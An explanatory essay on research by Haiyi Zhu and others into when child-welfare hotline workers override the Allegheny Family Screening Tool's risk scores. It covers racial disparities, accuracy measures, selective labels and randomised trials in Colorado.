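# Haiyi Zhu on human-AI complementarity and worker discretion in algorithmic decisions

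## What can a worker know that a risk score cannot?

Haiyi Zhu is an associate professor of human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, where she directs the Social AI Group. She describes herself as both a designer of AI applications and a social scientist who studies how people behave around them. Much of her work concerns building human values into algorithms. In 2018, she, Bowen Yu, Aaron Halfaker and Loren Terveen published a method called value-sensitive algorithm design. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) also lists two talks on using the "complementary strengths" of human and algorithmic judgment in child welfare, one at the Toyota Research Institute in November 2021 and one for the University of Maine in February 2022.

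Those talks came out of a collaboration with Kenneth Holstein, Steven Wu and their students at Carnegie Mellon. The group studied the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. Since August 2016 the hotline's staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The staff may decide against the score, and the group wanted to know what happens when they do.

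### One report, from call to decision

When a teacher, relative or neighbour phones to report a concern about a household, state law determines whether the county must investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), explains that the county must investigate every allegation that meets the legal definition of abuse but can choose whether to investigate other reports, which mostly allege neglect. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to build the tool.) The county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) gives truancy and parents' substance use as further examples of these discretionary reports. Discretionary reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The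 county uses the score only when deciding whether to investigate these reports.

The call screener, the worker who takes the call, records the allegation and everyone living in the household. The screener then looks up their names in a county data warehouse that links child welfare files with jail, juvenile probation and behavioral health records. A typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes. The screener then runs the AFST with one click. The model scores every child in the household, but the screener sees only the highest score.

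That number is a rank, not a probability. In the second version of the tool, each step on the scale covers five percent of the child-level records used for the model, so a 20 means that the child's predicted risk is in the top five percent (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). Because the tool displays the highest score among the children, a household with five children has five chances of a high score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives the bands that staff saw as 1 to 9 for low risk, 10 to 14 for medium and 15 to 20 for high.

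The screener recommends either screening the report in, which sends it for investigation, or screening it out, which closes it without one. It is unclear whether the screener makes this recommendation before or after seeing the score. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) write in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that the screener runs the tool first and uses the score in the recommendation, while Cheng and colleagues write that the recommendation comes first, even though the same ten people wrote both papers. The order matters because a screener who recommends before seeing the score gives the supervisor an opinion that the score has not influenced.

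The supervisor reads the file, the recommendation and the score, may send the file back for more facts, and makes the final decision. In the tool's first version, a score of 18 or more for foster care risk made the report a "mandatory screen-in", although supervisors could override it by documenting a reason. Between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool flagged 29.3 percent of children in discretionary reports this way, and supervisors screened out about one in five of those children.

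The county has since replaced the flag with defaults (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). If the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16, the screener sees "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software preselects screen-in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least 7, it preselects screen-out. Supervisors can change either default. If they screen a report in, an investigator who never sees the score visits the home.

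### What the number predicts

Version 1 combined two models. One estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county screened the report in, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county screened it out. The tool displayed the higher score.

Version 2, which Allegheny County introduced in December 2018, kept only the foster care model. A high chance of another report need not mean danger, since a parent in a custody fight may phone the hotline repeatedly, and Vaithianathan and colleagues add that incoming calls are the most racially disproportionate stage of the process. The new version added birth records and the broad type of allegation, and dropped public benefits data, whose format had changed. The developers also replaced ordinary logistic regression with LASSO, a form of regression that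 discards weak predictors; it kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. The model ranks a child whom a court later placed in foster care above one who was not placed about 76 percent of the time (74 percent for Black children, 77 for others). County figures also refer to a version 3, with scores from July 2019. In autumn 2026 the tool was still in use, and the county's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* described it as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it.

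Foster care placement is a proxy outcome, a recorded event that stands in for the harm people care about. The developers had little alternative, since nobody can measure the true rate of maltreatment. But placement also depends on what officials do, so a model that predicts placement may partly be predicting their decisions. The county responds in the department's FAQ that a judge decides on placement, with lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, so the outcome is "reasonably independent" of the agency. That is a fair point about the last step, but the agency still chooses which families to investigate.

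Vaithianathan and colleagues looked for outside evidence in hospital records. For children in the high-risk group, the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury were 1.73 times those of other children, which suggests that the score tracks something beyond how officials behave. As a check, they ran the same comparison for cancer, which abuse does not cause, and reported no strong link. But among non-Black children, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, slightly above the 1.60 for abusive injury. This may be noise because there were so few cancers, but the score could also partly reflect which children use the hospital.

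### Facts outside the model

The model estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that the outcome Y occurs (Y = 1) given the records X that it receives. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023), which Zhu did not co-author, defines unobservables as features Z that influence Y but are not available to the model. A hotline worker can look up much of X and hears some of Z on the phone, but nobody at the county learns the rest of Z.

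The worker therefore wants a different quantity, P(Y = 1 | X, Z), for whatever part of Z has come to light. The two are related by an average:

Suppose a risk score estimates the probability of an outcome, Y = 1, from recorded data X, and a worker also knows a fact Z about the case that isn't in the data. The probability given X alone is an average over the possible values z of that fact, weighted by how likely each value is given X: P(Y = 1 | X) = Σ P(Y = 1 | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X). The worker knows which value of Z applies to this case, so they can consider the risk for that value instead of the average.

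So an estimate can be right for a group of families as a whole but wrong for every family in it. In an invented example, Y is serious harm itself, and the county wants to investigate whenever the chance of harm exceeds 20 percent. A hundred reports have identical records, each with a violent adult on file. In 60 households the adult still lives with the children, and harm follows in 30. In the other 40 the adult has left for good, and harm follows in 2. The model estimates a 32 percent chance of harm for all hundred, so the county would investigate every report. For a worker who knows that the adult has left, the chance is 5 percent, and the right decision is to screen the report out.

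The worker still has to be right about the departure. If callers who say the adult has gone are wrong half the time, the chance of harm is 27.5 percent, halfway between 5 and 50, and the investigation should go ahead. With these numbers, the information must be true at least two times in three to justify going against the score.

Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors, and collected similar real cases. One report had a high score that seemed to come mainly from the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and staff screened the report out. Another had a low score, but staff screened it in because the caller described a worrying visiting relative who was not in the model's inputs. Some families had high scores after repeated earlier reports that the screeners read as retaliation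 between parents.

In a fourth case, a parent had a criminal record with no new entries for ten years. The screener, who had other signs of a "new life", set the record aside. Those other signs may well have been missing from the model's data, but the ten clean years were probably already in it. A model fitted to tens of thousands of records could plausibly judge better than a person how much weight old convictions deserve.

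Adding allegation types in version 2 moved only a little of Z, the information workers have and the model lacks, into X, the model's inputs. The model can use the category "Parent/Child Conflict", but not what the parent did, who saw it or why that person is calling now.

### Why past records cannot show who was right

The county has years of decisions and outcomes, but these records don't directly show whether the workers or the score chose better. Suppose every child has two possible outcomes, Y(1) if the county screens the report in and Y(0) if it screens it out. The records contain only Y(1) for reports that were screened in and only Y(0) for those that were screened out. The missing outcome doesn't affect the comparison where worker and score agree, but where they disagree, it is always the outcome under the score's choice.

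Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects the model as well. The developers of version 2 had 82,211 child-level records from 2010 to 2014 but could use only the 45,801 in which staff had screened the child in. The 76 percent figure comes from the same pool, so it doesn't measure how well the model performs on children whom workers had screened out. Statistical corrections exist, but as Holstein and colleagues point out, they depend on the assumption that humans see nothing relevant that the model lacks. That is hard to believe at a hotline, where the worker has just spoken with the caller.

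The county's case for the tool has the same problem. Before the AFST, according to the department's FAQ, staff screened out one in four of the children whom the model scored as highest risk. Among these highest-risk children, nine in ten of those screened out were reported again, and half of those screened in entered foster care. The placement rate for children screened in may not apply to those screened out, because workers chose whom to screen out, perhaps based on something reassuring in the call. The nine in ten figure measures repeat reports, an outcome that the developers later dropped because it was a poor sign of danger. The figures for the lowest-risk cases are stronger evidence, because the county observed what happened after staff investigated. Staff investigated 48 percent of these cases, and only one percent of those investigations led to placement within two years. The records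 evidently held information that the workers were not using.

An investigation also changes the outcome it is supposed to test, because an official in the home may find grounds for removal, or services may make removal unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues assume, though they say they do not know, that a child is less likely to enter foster care after a screen-out than after a screen-in, and more likely to be the subject of another report. If so, the fact that a high-scoring child stayed at home after a screen-out is only weak evidence that the worker was right, since placement was less likely without an investigation. The workers were no better able to judge this than the researchers, since screeners did not learn what happened to the families, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note.

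### Complementarity, automation and approval

Complementarity means that a person and a model together make decisions with a lower expected loss than either would alone. Testing for it requires comparing their joint decisions with the worker's alone and with the model's alone. Rittenhouse and colleagues make the first comparison, between decisions made with the AFST and workers' decisions before it was introduced. Cheng and colleagues mainly make the second. They compare workers' decisions made with the tool to a hypothetical policy that screens in every report scoring 15 or more, and find a smaller gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children when workers take part. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the AFST was not designed to run without people. But it is still needed to determine whether workers improve on the score.

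The algorithm-only policy is full automation, and some critics fear that a county short of money might one day adopt it. A supervisor who accepts every default makes the same decisions as that policy, and nothing learned from the phone call affects them. The county's protocols make this easier than it needs to be, since supervisors must explain in writing why they reject a high-risk default but not why they accept one. Even a worker willing to use their own judgment can go wrong by giving extra weight to a fact the score already includes, which is a real danger when most screeners know little about what goes into the score.

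Workers can also err by setting the score aside. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded mid-range scores, paid attention to very high or very low ones, and were unlikely to change a decision to fit the score. They did not oppose the tool on principle, but when they departed from it, they cited its heavy use of historical data and its lack of context. Every score lacks context, so workers can raise that objection in any case, even when the call contained nothing that should change the decision.

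## What happened when Allegheny County workers disagreed with the score?

Workers can always say that a score lacks context, so the complaint alone doesn't show that their overrides helped. To look for the effect of overrides, Cheng and colleagues, with Zhu as last author, used county records to compare the decisions workers made with the tool between August 2016 and May 2018 against an algorithm-only policy of screening in every report that scores 15 or more. In July 2021 they also visited the hotline to learn how workers made their decisions.

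### A smaller racial gap

The records held 51,750 entries on 33,613 children, with one entry for each child in each report. The algorithm-only policy would have screened in 71.0 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children. Workers screened in 61.8 percent of Black children and 52.8 percent of white children. The screen-in disparity, the difference between the two groups' rates, was 20 percentage points under the policy and 9 points under the workers.

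The authors chose 15 as the cut-off because the tool's display marks scores of 15 and above as high risk, and because it produced an overall screen-in rate close to the real one. Among cut-offs from 10 upward, 15 gives the algorithm its second-largest disparity, but the workers' disparity was smaller than the algorithm's at every one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), which Zhu did not co-author, studied erroneous scores in the same county and also found much smaller disparities with workers than with the algorithm alone. In some studies of bail, by contrast, judges who departed from risk scores widened the racial gap.

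Workers disagreed with the policy in both directions. They screened out 22.3 percent of all Black children despite a high score, and 17.6 percent of all white children, which took about 4.7 points off the disparity. They also screened in 13.1 percent of Black children and 19.5 percent of white children whom the policy would have screened out, which took off another 6.4 points. (The paper's text prints 29.5 percent for the last figure. Its own table of counts rules that out, since workers would then have screened in about 63 percent of white children.)

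These are shares of all children of each race, and Black children were more likely to have a high score. The same figures imply that workers screened out about 31 percent of high-scoring Black children and 35 percent of high-scoring white children. Among children with lower scores, they screened in 45 percent of Black children and 40 percent of white children. So at both score levels, workers were slightly more likely to investigate a Black child. Differences in risk may explain some of this, because 52 percent of high-scoring Black children had the mandatory flag, compared with 44 percent of high-scoring white children.

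The disparity fell anyway because workers followed the score only loosely. They screened in about 67 percent of high-scoring children and 42 percent of the rest, whereas the policy would have screened in all of the first group and none of the second. A racial difference in scores therefore had about a quarter of the effect on who was investigated that it would have had under the policy. If workers had applied those two rates equally to both races, the disparity would have been about 5 points, and tossing a coin for every report would have brought it close to zero. The smaller disparity is good evidence that workers did not defer to the score, but much weaker evidence that they disagreed with it about the right families.

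### The corrected data

In April 2022 county staff told the researchers that the county's own analysts used a different dataset and different exclusions. The county sent new files on April 27. Two days later, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) published *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, in which they reran every calculation. The new files had fewer errors in children's identities and a better marker for families with open cases, whose reports staff screen in automatically. The number of entries fell to 35,697.

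The table gives both sets of results. The last column and the row for the mandatory flag are calculations from the published tables.

| Data and policy | Black children screened in (%) | White children screened in (%) | Disparity (points) | Both groups together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, algorithm-only | 71.0 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 62 |
| Original, workers | 61.8 | 52.8 | 9.0 | 58 |
| Corrected, algorithm-only | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 | 59 |
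| Corrected, workers | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 | 47 |
| Corrected, mandatory flag only | 32.5 | 20.8 | 11.7 | 27 |

The disparity result held in the corrected data, but one reason for choosing 15 as the cut-off did not. The algorithm-only policy investigates about 59 percent of children and the workers about 47 percent, so some of the difference in disparity could come from the policy investigating more families. A rule that screened in only children with the mandatory flag would investigate about 27 percent, far fewer than the workers did, and its disparity would still be 11.7 points. The flag uses only the foster care model, so it isn't simply a higher cut-off on the same score. Still, a rule that investigated as many children as the workers did would very probably have had a larger disparity than theirs.

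The corrected data also show a smaller change in the racial disparity in workers' decisions after the county introduced the tool. In the original data, the disparity fell from 11.3 points in the year and a half before the tool to 9 points after it. In the corrected data, it fell from 7.8 to 7.1. The tool may not have caused even this small drop, because the county introduced it for all reports at once, without randomisation, and Pennsylvania had changed its child protection law at the end of 2014. The simplest reading is that workers left the disparity about the same.

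For *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), the Associated Press asked the county about the research. Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, called the comparison a "hypothetical scenario" far removed from how staff use the tool, and said the county would never let the tool decide on its own. The county did not dispute the figures but objected that the researchers had used old data, and the researchers then reran the analysis. The county also gave the reporters an unpublished analysis in which the tool's developers found that it had no statistically significant effect on the disparity. In May 2022, Allegheny County published a reply to what it considered inaccuracies in the article. Its page on the tool also lists a response from the Carnegie Mellon researchers to inaccuracies in the account of their work.

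Dalton is right that the policy is hypothetical, and Cheng and colleagues also call it that. A more serious problem is that a smaller disparity isn't necessarily fairer. If the Black children whom callers report are at greater risk of harm, some difference in screen-in rates is warranted, and removing it would leave some children in danger. But removing a difference caused by biased reporting or heavier surveillance of poor families would spare families needless investigations. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the disparity the workers removed was warranted and how much was not. To find out, researchers would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on who gets reported and investigated.

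Overrides are also hard to count accurately. Until December 2017, a technical fault caused the tool to display wrong scores for some reports, and the researchers used recomputed scores instead. This is the right way to estimate what a working algorithm would have done, but a worker who accepted a wrong score on the screen can appear in the data as having disagreed with the tool.

### Which was more accurate?

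Cheng and colleagues counted a screen-in as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or if someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a screen-out as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the algorithm-only policy was correct for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the policy was correct for 48.4 percent and the workers for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate, even on the outcomes the tool was built to predict.

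The accuracy measure probably explains much of the reversal. Most children had neither outcome, so a screen-out usually counts as correct. The accuracy rates that Cheng and colleagues give for each score imply that a county that investigated nobody would have been correct for about 78 percent of children in the original data, far more than either the workers or the policy. Almost anything that lowers the screen-in rate will therefore raise accuracy. The correction lowered the workers' screen-in rate from 58 to 47 percent, probably because it removed many automatic investigations, but hardly changed the policy's rate.

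The same problem undermines a result that seems to favour the workers. Among children with the mandatory flag, the workers' decisions were correct for 37.5 percent and the policy's for 32.1 percent. But supervisors had screened out 21 percent of these children, and if they had picked the same share at random, decisions would have been correct for about 40 percent of all the flagged children. This doesn't prove that supervisors chose badly, because screened-out children are probably more likely to be reported again, and a new report counts as a mistake by the supervisor. At every score from 1 to 9, the workers were less accurate than the policy because they investigated many children who then had neither outcome.

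### What the workers knew

The records do not contain workers' reasons, so the team went to the office to observe the workers. Over two visits, researchers asked them to think aloud as they handled reports, and interviewed them afterwards. Kawakami and colleagues report that they watched screeners take 32 calls, but only seven of these led to a recommendation made with the tool. The two supervisors they observed made 14 decisions with it. The sample is small, and the visits came three years after the period the records cover, by which time the county was using a newer version of the tool.

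What workers said about themselves was not always reliable either. One screener said that the score had never changed a recommendation, but during the observation the same screener switched from screen-out to screen-in because the score was high. (Workers also felt pressure not to override too often.)

In the clearest overrides, the screener relied on a single fact, such as knowing that a child's father was in jail. In another case, a divorced couple had called the hotline about each other three times, and none of the reports had been substantiated. The screener thought the calls were retaliation, but the tool treats earlier reports as a sign of risk regardless of why they were made. The screener's judgment is less certain here than in the first case, because a parent in a custody dispute could also be telling the truth.

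Workers also went against low scores. One caller alleged that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool's default was to screen the report out, but the screener considered the allegation serious, found a similar earlier report, and said they would override the default. The screener used the content of the allegation, which the model receives only as a broad category.

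Other cases are weaker evidence that workers add information. In one, a friend had reported a single mother of four for drug use and neglect, and the score was 11. The screener recommended an investigation because of the drug allegation, the children's young ages, a recent truancy report and dental problems in some of the children, taken together, and said one or two of these would not have been enough. But a statistical model also adds up risk factors, and the county's records already contained the children's ages and the truancy report.

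In another case the score was 20, and the screener wanted to screen the report out because the child was already in custody. Cheng and colleagues describe this as the tool over-scoring the family, but the score may have been a reasonable estimate of risk. The screener's point was that an investigation would achieve nothing, and a risk score doesn't measure whether an investigation would help.

In a blog post about the study, Stapleton recounts that workers weren't surprised when the researchers showed them the gap between the tool's recommendations and their own decisions. Six screeners and three supervisors believed that the tool scored families too high if they had long public records and too low if they had few records. One screener described a fifteen-year-old boy who needed nine root canals. His dentist had known for years that he was missing appointments but had not reported him, which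 the screener attributed to the boy being white.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that workers narrowed the racial gap by correcting for differences in records that arise because Black families tend to have more contact with public agencies. The breakdown by score gives this explanation little support, because workers discounted high scores slightly less often for Black children than for white children. Most workers described the smaller gap as a side effect of looking at the whole case, though five screeners said they considered a family's race to allow for bias in who gets reported.

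Workers also discussed hard cases with one another. Officially, one screener and one supervisor handled each report, but the staff sat close together, overheard each other's calls and sometimes recognised a caller or a family. Supervisors who were unsure about a report asked other supervisors what they would do. One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues about discussing a score of 19 that nothing in the allegations seemed to justify. If a report had gaps or involved a child under four, a supervisor could also send someone to check on the family before deciding.

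Such a visit can bring in new facts, and a colleague may remember something that isn't in the file. Cheng and colleagues suspect that these conversations also reduced individual bias, but they could not test this. The conversations were informal, so it is unclear how many reports they affected. People who share an office can also share the same mistaken ideas about the tool.

### What the workers were trying to predict

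Many workers thought the model predicted the wrong things, so some of the disagreement would remain even if it had every fact they had. Five screeners and two supervisors said that a second report, or re-referral, doesn't necessarily mean a child is at risk. One supervisor imagined a first call about a mother smoking on the porch with a newborn, then a second about her beating a ten-year-old. The second call would make the decision to screen out the first look like a mistake, although the calls were unrelated.

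Four screeners and one supervisor objected to foster care placement as well. One screener said most placements followed conflicts between parents and children rather than abuse, a claim that Cheng and colleagues did not verify. Another pointed out that the agency's involvement raises the chance of placement, since only the agency can remove a child.

The workers looked for danger in the near future, asking callers whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds, and whether the parents had problems with drugs or violence. The tool predicts risk over the next two years. Its developers intended this difference, hoping the score would make workers consider long-term risk alongside immediate safety. Kawakami and colleagues found that some workers were open to the idea but did not know how to combine the two. Others thought long-term risk had no place in a screening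 decision.

Cheng and colleagues therefore argue that researchers who measure workers' accuracy may be judging them on "a game that they are not playing". This is a good reason not to call workers inaccurate just because they predict placement badly, but it doesn't show that they judge immediate danger well. If they neglect long-term risk, they may miss harm that builds up slowly. Cheng and colleagues propose that researchers work out what workers are trying to predict, find a way to measure it, and repeat the comparison. The hospital injuries that Vaithianathan and colleagues examined may come closer to what workers are trying to predict than placement does, as Cheng and colleagues point out, but many of the outcomes that workers look for may not involve hospitalization.

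## When does overriding a score improve outcomes?

Whichever outcome a county measures, overriding scores helps only if workers are right often enough when they do it. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either fixes a mistake or makes one. Suppose workers override n scores, and the score was wrong in a share q of those cases. They fix qn mistakes and make (1 − q)n new ones, so the number of correct decisions changes by n(2q − 1). If all mistakes are equally harmful, overriding helps only when q is more than one half.

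Suppose a score is right in 70 of 100 cases, and a worker overrides it in 20 cases, 12 of which the score got wrong. The worker fixes 12 mistakes and makes 8, so 74 cases end up right. If the score had been wrong in only 8 of those 20, just 66 cases would have ended up right. The worker would still have spotted errors better than chance, since 20 cases picked at random would include about 6. A worker can therefore know something useful that the model lacks and still do harm by acting on it too often.

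Mistakes in child welfare are not all equally bad, however. Let M be how bad it is to miss harm that an investigation would have prevented, and N how bad a needless investigation is. Screening out high-scoring families improves outcomes only if q is above M/(M + N). Screening in low-scoring families improves outcomes if q is above N/(M + N). If missing harm is four times as bad as a needless investigation, those thresholds are 80 percent and 20 percent.

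At that ratio, the worker who was right in 12 of 20 overrides would make outcomes worse overall by screening families out, avoiding 12 needless investigations but missing 8 cases of harm, which count as much as 32 needless investigations. Outcomes would improve if the same worker's overrides screened families in, since they would catch 12 cases of harm and cause 8 needless investigations. Someone who thinks that investigations hurt families badly would put N closer to M, which makes screening out easier to justify.

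### Scores that were wrong by accident

Researchers cannot calculate q from the county's records, because nobody sees what would have happened under the score's choice. Allegheny County's technical fault helps with part of this problem, because researchers know both the score shown and the correct score for the affected reports. Some database queries had returned zero when the true value was not zero, so the model used incomplete histories. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones.

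In the 2020 first version of their paper, Fogliato and colleagues looked at reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15. Workers screened in almost 60 percent of the reports whose score should have been higher, and around 30 percent of the others. After investigating, the county opened cases for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Workers screened in about the same share of reports that deserved the mandatory flag, however low the displayed score was.

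Workers were less clearly able to spot scores that were too high. They screened in 66 percent of reports shown with a mandatory flag and 57 percent of those where the flag was a mistake, but the later version of the paper includes only 41 reports with a mistaken flag. In that version, Fogliato and colleagues also found a hint that the flag misled workers. Workers were more likely to screen in a report with a mistaken flag than a comparable report without one, and the resulting investigations were less likely to lead to services or a reopened case. Neither difference met the paper's standard for statistical significance. Because so few flags were mistaken, nearly all the flags that supervisors overrode must have been calculated correctly, and the fault cannot justify those overrides.

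The fault did not affect reports at random, either. Among reports with the same correct score, the odds of a screen-in were about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score was too low. If workers had only recognized the fault and corrected for it, they would have treated these reports like the others, so the families probably differed in ways that the score did not capture. A query that wrongly returns zero changes the score only if there was something to count, so the fault mostly affected families with records.

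Workers could still look up those records, so much of the information they added was probably X, the data the model should have had, rather than Z, the facts outside it. The study is good evidence that they did not blindly follow a broken score, but many of them had learned the job before the tool arrived. Fogliato and colleagues ask whether people who start with a score on the screen would check the records as carefully.

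### A trial of access to the score

Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial in one of Colorado's largest counties, where teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The tool they tested resembled the AFST and also predicted foster care placement. It used nothing from the current report, and workers could already look up nearly all the data it did use.

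The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. Households were randomly assigned so that teams could see a score for some but not for others, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. Using the score was voluntary, but teams wrote it down in at least 73 percent of the decisions where they had it.

To measure harm, the researchers used statewide hospital records, which depend less on the agency's own decisions than foster care placements do. They combined six measures into an index: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, substance exposure, confirmed maltreatment and intentional injury. Access to the score lowered this index by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Injury admissions fell by 21 percent from an average of 0.166 per child, though this result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for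 significance (p = 0.068). All six measures fell. The researchers had specified the measures in advance, but not how they would combine them.

The trial found no significant change in foster care placements or new reports, the outcomes that Cheng and colleagues used to judge accuracy in Allegheny County. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on placements. Still, a score could apparently help children without visibly improving the outcomes that agencies usually track.

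Teams with the score seem to have chosen better than teams without it among families with similar scores. They did not investigate more families overall, or more families with high scores, and in both groups of teams the chance of an investigation hardly varied with the score. Children whom teams with the score screened out had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than those screened out by teams without it, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children whom teams with the score screened in, compared with 6 percent for teams without it.

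The meeting notes give some idea of why. Teams with the score wrote more about who had custody, which other children were in the home, and what was new or urgent. Nearly all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score made it easier for workers to piece together a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. Workers may also have considered whether an investigation would help. Thirty percent of the children with the highest scores had already been through one in the previous year, so another might have prevented little for them.

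The results for Black children rest on only 170 children. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. With the tool, the two rates were similar. But some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23 children, and the estimated 13-point fall across all Black children was imprecise. Earlier drafts also reported a highly significant narrowing of the gaps in harm between demographic groups, but that result came from a software error. The current version finds no significant narrowing.

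### What the trial can say about overrides

Every team in the trial could make its own decisions, whether or not it had a score. The trial therefore tests the effect of giving teams a score, not the effect of letting them override it. Testing the effect of overrides directly would require a third group of families whose cases were decided using the score alone, which the law did not allow.

The nearest thing to a test is a comparison of children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out. Their later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams worked without the tool, and 0.1 above when they had it (p = 0.070 for the difference). Teams screened out about the same share of high-scoring children either way, so seeing the score may have helped them recognise which of these children they could safely screen out.

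In place of the missing third set, Grimon and Mills simulated an algorithm-only rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, about the same share that workers investigated. They applied it to the families whose teams had no score:

- Where the workers and the rule agreed, the researchers used the recorded outcome.
- Where only the workers had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
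- Where only the rule would have investigated, they subtracted a hypothetical benefit from the recorded harm and tried a range of values.

Although these assumptions favour the rule, workers with the score did slightly better than it did unless the benefit of an investigation was implausibly large. The difference was within the margin of error. The rule would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did. This comparison relies on a simulation, whereas the evidence that the score helped the workers is experimental.

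The tool's developers supplied the scores and the random assignments, and the study is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein. The hospital records came from the state's hospital association, so these connections are a weaker reason to dismiss the main result.

### Teams that had already made up their minds

A similar tool had much less influence in Douglas County, Colorado. Martin Eiermann, Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Wildeman analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings there, covering 207 reports. The county randomly varied whether teams had access to the score. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on a report, and the researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In both, the team had planned to screen the report out and became more cautious after seeing a score of 16 or 20.

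Across all the reports, the score had no significant association with the decision (p = 0.72). Grimon and Mills found a similarly flat relationship in a trial where outcomes improved, so this result alone does not show that workers ignored the score. In the transcripts, teams accepted a score and moved on when it matched their view, but otherwise looked for reasons why it might be wrong. One caseworker said of a score of 12, "That's a very neutral number for me."

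Some of the workers' reasons were sound. In four cases, they justified a screen-out by noting that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had been sent to a substance abuse counsellor. Others came from misunderstanding the tool. One caseworker thought a score was low because the only history was a drink-driving charge, but the tool did not use parents' criminal records.

When teams saw the score may explain part of the difference between the two counties. Douglas County told its teams to look at the score after they had discussed the report and reached a view. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, someone read out the score after the team had heard the allegation but before the discussion. The comparison is only suggestive, because neither trial randomised this order and the Douglas County transcripts contain no later outcomes for the children. Seeing the score late protects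 a team's independent judgment but leaves the score little chance to change the discussion.

### When discretion does harm

Research on bail is less favourable to overrides. In a 2019 study of Kentucky, Alex Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. According to Fogliato and colleagues' summary of the study, the gap grew because judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Recommendations to release therefore helped white defendants more, even when Black defendants received the same recommendations.

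Grimon and Mills cite work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang on judges' discretion to support the claims that people sometimes make questionable overrides and that experts can partly correct an algorithm's biases. These claims can both be true if some judges are better than others at deciding when to override. In the first version of their paper, Fogliato and colleagues note earlier research in which people improved when given a model's predictions but still did worse than the model alone.

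A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone helps explain why results vary so much. According to Grimon and Mills, it suggests that people and algorithms together are more likely to outperform either alone when the people are better at part of the task and know which part. Hotline workers are often better at part of the task because they hear the allegation, which the model does not receive. The Douglas County transcripts show that they less often know which part they are better at. Workers can also improve outcomes by pursuing goals that the model leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues describe a study of shops in which managers improved on an automatic ordering system by considering the cost of handling goods.

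Private information does not prevent bias, though, since a biased worker can use it selectively. In Allegheny County, Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers responded to the score differently by race. But at the same score, the odds of a screen-in were about 1.5 times as high when a report involved a Black child, both before and after the county introduced the tool. In Kentucky, by contrast, the racial difference was in how judges treated the recommendation itself.

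Child welfare workers have an incentive to investigate, because an agency that misses a fatal case faces public anger, while a needless investigation rarely makes the news. If M is high, favouring investigation may be right, but individual workers seem to do so to very different degrees. Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova, in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that senior hotline workers were far more likely than others to screen reports in, even at the same score. Unless senior workers handle riskier calls, a family's chance of an investigation depends partly on which worker takes the call. A study that Fogliato and colleagues describe found that judges in Maryland instead favoured leniency. They followed sentencing recommendations that were too low by mistake, but discounted those that were too high.

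Feedback should matter too, because workers who never learn what happened to a family can't tell which of their overrides were mistakes. None of these studies varied feedback, so this is a guess. Time pressure has been easier to study, and Fogliato and colleagues cite research linking it to overreliance on decision aids.

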